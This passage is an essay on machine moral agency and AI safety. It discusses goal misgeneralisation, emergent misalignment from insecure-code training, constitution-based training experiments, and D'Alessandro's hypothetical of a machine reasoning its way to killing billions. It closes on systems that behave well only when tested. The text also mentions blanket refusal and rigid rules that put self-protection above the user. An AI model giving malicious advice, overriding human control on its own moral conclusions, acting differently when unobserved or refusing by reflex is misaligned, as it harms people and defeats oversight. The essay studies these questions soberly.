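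Arvan's examples are most convincing against a machine that applies a written definition mechanically. Today's chatbots learned to use words such as "suffering" from a vast range of human writing, and they can usually tell a tantrum from torture. They have taken the third of his routes, so the risk is that they have learned something slightly different from what we meant. He also does not think a more human kind of understanding would remove the danger, because a machine with a psychology like ours would probably share our moral failings.

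Experiments have shown that a machine can learn the wrong thing. In CoinRun, a video game, a character runs through a level to reach a coin. Researchers trained a program on levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end, jumping over the obstacles as skilfully as before. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had always gone together in training, as red and injury did in the child's house.

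### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training a language model on one subject can also change its behavior on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards the model also gave malicious advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Training on similar code did not have this effect when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model seems to have learned what the code implied about the character of someone who would write it for an unsuspecting user.

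Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* that good behaviour can spread in the same way. They first trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, to be helpful but not to be safe. If someone asked it whether morning or night was better for robbing a shop, it gave advice. A second model criticised and rewrote such answers according to a short constitution, and the researchers trained the first model on the improved versions. They used four constitutions, based on consequentialism, duty, virtue and subordination to human beings.

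Each round of training used 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safety answers. The safety answers covered many kinds of harm for some models, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others. The researchers removed anything from the narrow sets that overlapped with one other category, so that they could test the models on a kind of harm missing from their training data. They then gave every model 240 harmful requests and had another AI system judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, with the range across the four constitutions.

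| Safety training | All requests | Chemical and biological | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 97.6 | 90.7 |
| Many kinds of harm | 4.4–15.8 | 7.6–13.8 | 3.0–24.1 |
| Harassment only | 18.5–35.8 | 31.9–44.3 (removed from lessons) | 9.3–51.9 |
| Illegal acts only | 9.5–19.4 | 4.8–14.3 | 13.3–28.9 (removed from lessons) |

A child who had learned only to avoid red would not improve in this way with blue buttons. But the model should have refused every request on the test, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly, just as a child too timid to press any button would never press a wrong one. The 500 helpful answers in each round of training should have discouraged blanket refusal, but the percentages in the table don't rule it out.

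A further test makes it less likely that the models learned only to refuse. The researchers asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements about ethics. Models trained on consequentialist answers, even answers about harassment alone, agreed more with utilitarian statements than the other models did, and those trained on duty-based answers agreed more with statements about duty. A habit of refusing would not produce these differences. The subordinate models' responses matched their constitution less clearly.

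To explain their results, Del Pinal and colleagues hypothesize that a language model learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects one of them. A few hundred polite refusals of harassment would then be evidence that the model should play a decent character, who would also refuse to spread lies. The experiment used only one small model and two narrow kinds of training, so it is unclear how well the results apply to the much larger systems most people use.

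If the hypothesis is even roughly right, it limits the analogy with the red-button child. In the example, the button lesson is her whole moral education, but a language model has been trained on a great many descriptions of injuries, promises and betrayals before its safety training begins. Narrow safety training therefore doesn't imply that the model's responses will be narrow.

We also cannot infer that the model is a moral agent, because it may only be imitating one. Imitation might fail where the text it was trained on contains no good examples to follow.

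Developers have begun to take this kind of spread into account. In 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its chatbot Claude, which *Artificial Persons* describes as giving the model a general sense of what it ought to value. The constitution keeps a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make weapons of mass destruction, but otherwise relies on the model's judgement more than on strict rules. One of its examples is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model made to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

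The results on narrow training make this worry reasonable, but they do not show that Anthropic's alternative works. It is also hard to predict which principles will carry over best. In the study by Del Pinal and colleagues, the virtue-based model was the safest after training on many kinds of harm, but the consequentialist model was after training on harassment alone. The models trained to be subordinate gave the most harmful answers overall, whichever set of lessons they had. This is understandable, since their constitution required them to accept guidance from the user, and the user in this test was asking for something harmful.

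### Whether reliable conformity is enough

A safety engineer may reply that she doesn't care whether a machine is a moral agent. She wants it never to help anyone build a bomb, whether it refuses from conscience or from habit. For many machines, she is right. The owner of a robot floor cleaner needs to know that it won't push a toddler down the stairs, and a proof that it can't is better than any moral insight the robot could have.

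D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, further supports her by arguing that moral behaviour and safe behaviour do not always coincide. He calls an AI system morally aligned if plausible moral rules can assess almost anything it might do and largely determine what it does. He calls it safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. A rude and dishonest chatbot could be safe if only a few researchers ever talked to it. A strict consequentialist machine might sacrifice a roomful of people in a medical experiment if it expected the benefits to be greater.

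D'Alessandro thinks rules against causing harm can be dangerous too, though they look like the obvious remedy. Many philosophers who emphasise duties accept that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Anyone brought into existence will suffer pains as well as enjoy pleasures. If causing those pains by having a child counts as harming her, then having her is permissible only if the benefits to her are far greater than the harms. Someone who doubts that most lives are that good must conclude that having children is usually wrong.

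A machine that reached this conclusion might refuse to work in fertility clinics. But suppose it expected people to use it, or a later version of it, to settle other galaxies, which could bring at least 10<sup>23</sup> new beings into existence. Some philosophers hold that we should commit a smaller wrong now if that is the only way to keep ourselves from committing many similar wrongs later. A machine that agreed with them could decide to kill the ten billion people who might use it this way. It would be acting on principles that respectable philosophers defend, and it might apply them without error.

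An absolute ban on killing people, the obvious solution, would have to specify how much risk it allows. D'Alessandro points out that almost every action carries some tiny risk of serious harm, so a ban on all such risks would stop the machine from doing anything. If the ban allows risks below a certain level, we have to choose that level, and the ban still gives no guidance when every option is above it. For example, a machine that had to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction would also need a way to rank those outcomes.

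When safety and morality conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, D'Alessandro would put safety first. One of his reasons is that we can usually undo a safety measure but could never undo our own extinction. Another is that we could not be certain that the machine's moral principles were correct or that it was applying them properly.

All of this is a reason not to trust a machine merely because it follows a moral theory, but it does not show that a machine could be safe everywhere without any grasp of moral reasons. D'Alessandro observes that ordinary people would take it as strong evidence against their favourite theory if they found that it allowed the destruction of humanity, and he thinks we cannot rely on a machine to do the same. But people who reject a theory on these grounds are recognising that billions of deaths are a reason against it, which is the kind of ability step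 2 requires of a moral agent.

The engineer's position is therefore weaker when a machine must act in situations nobody can list beforehand. Such a machine needs some way to tell what matters in a new case, whether or not we call that moral agency. Railton thinks capable machines should be able to question the goals we give them when they see evidence of harm or bias, and that machines without this ability would be more dangerous. D'Alessandro's example shows what could go wrong if such a machine also acted on its conclusions without restraint. On a smaller scale, a hospital wants a gifted trainee surgeon to object if she thinks an operation is a mistake, but it does not let her remove an organ on her own authority.

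Testing an advanced system is also harder than testing the floor cleaner, because the system may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Its good behaviour in tests could then be like that of a child who leaves the button alone only while an adult is watching. Researchers would have to find out what the system does when it has no reason to think anyone is checking.
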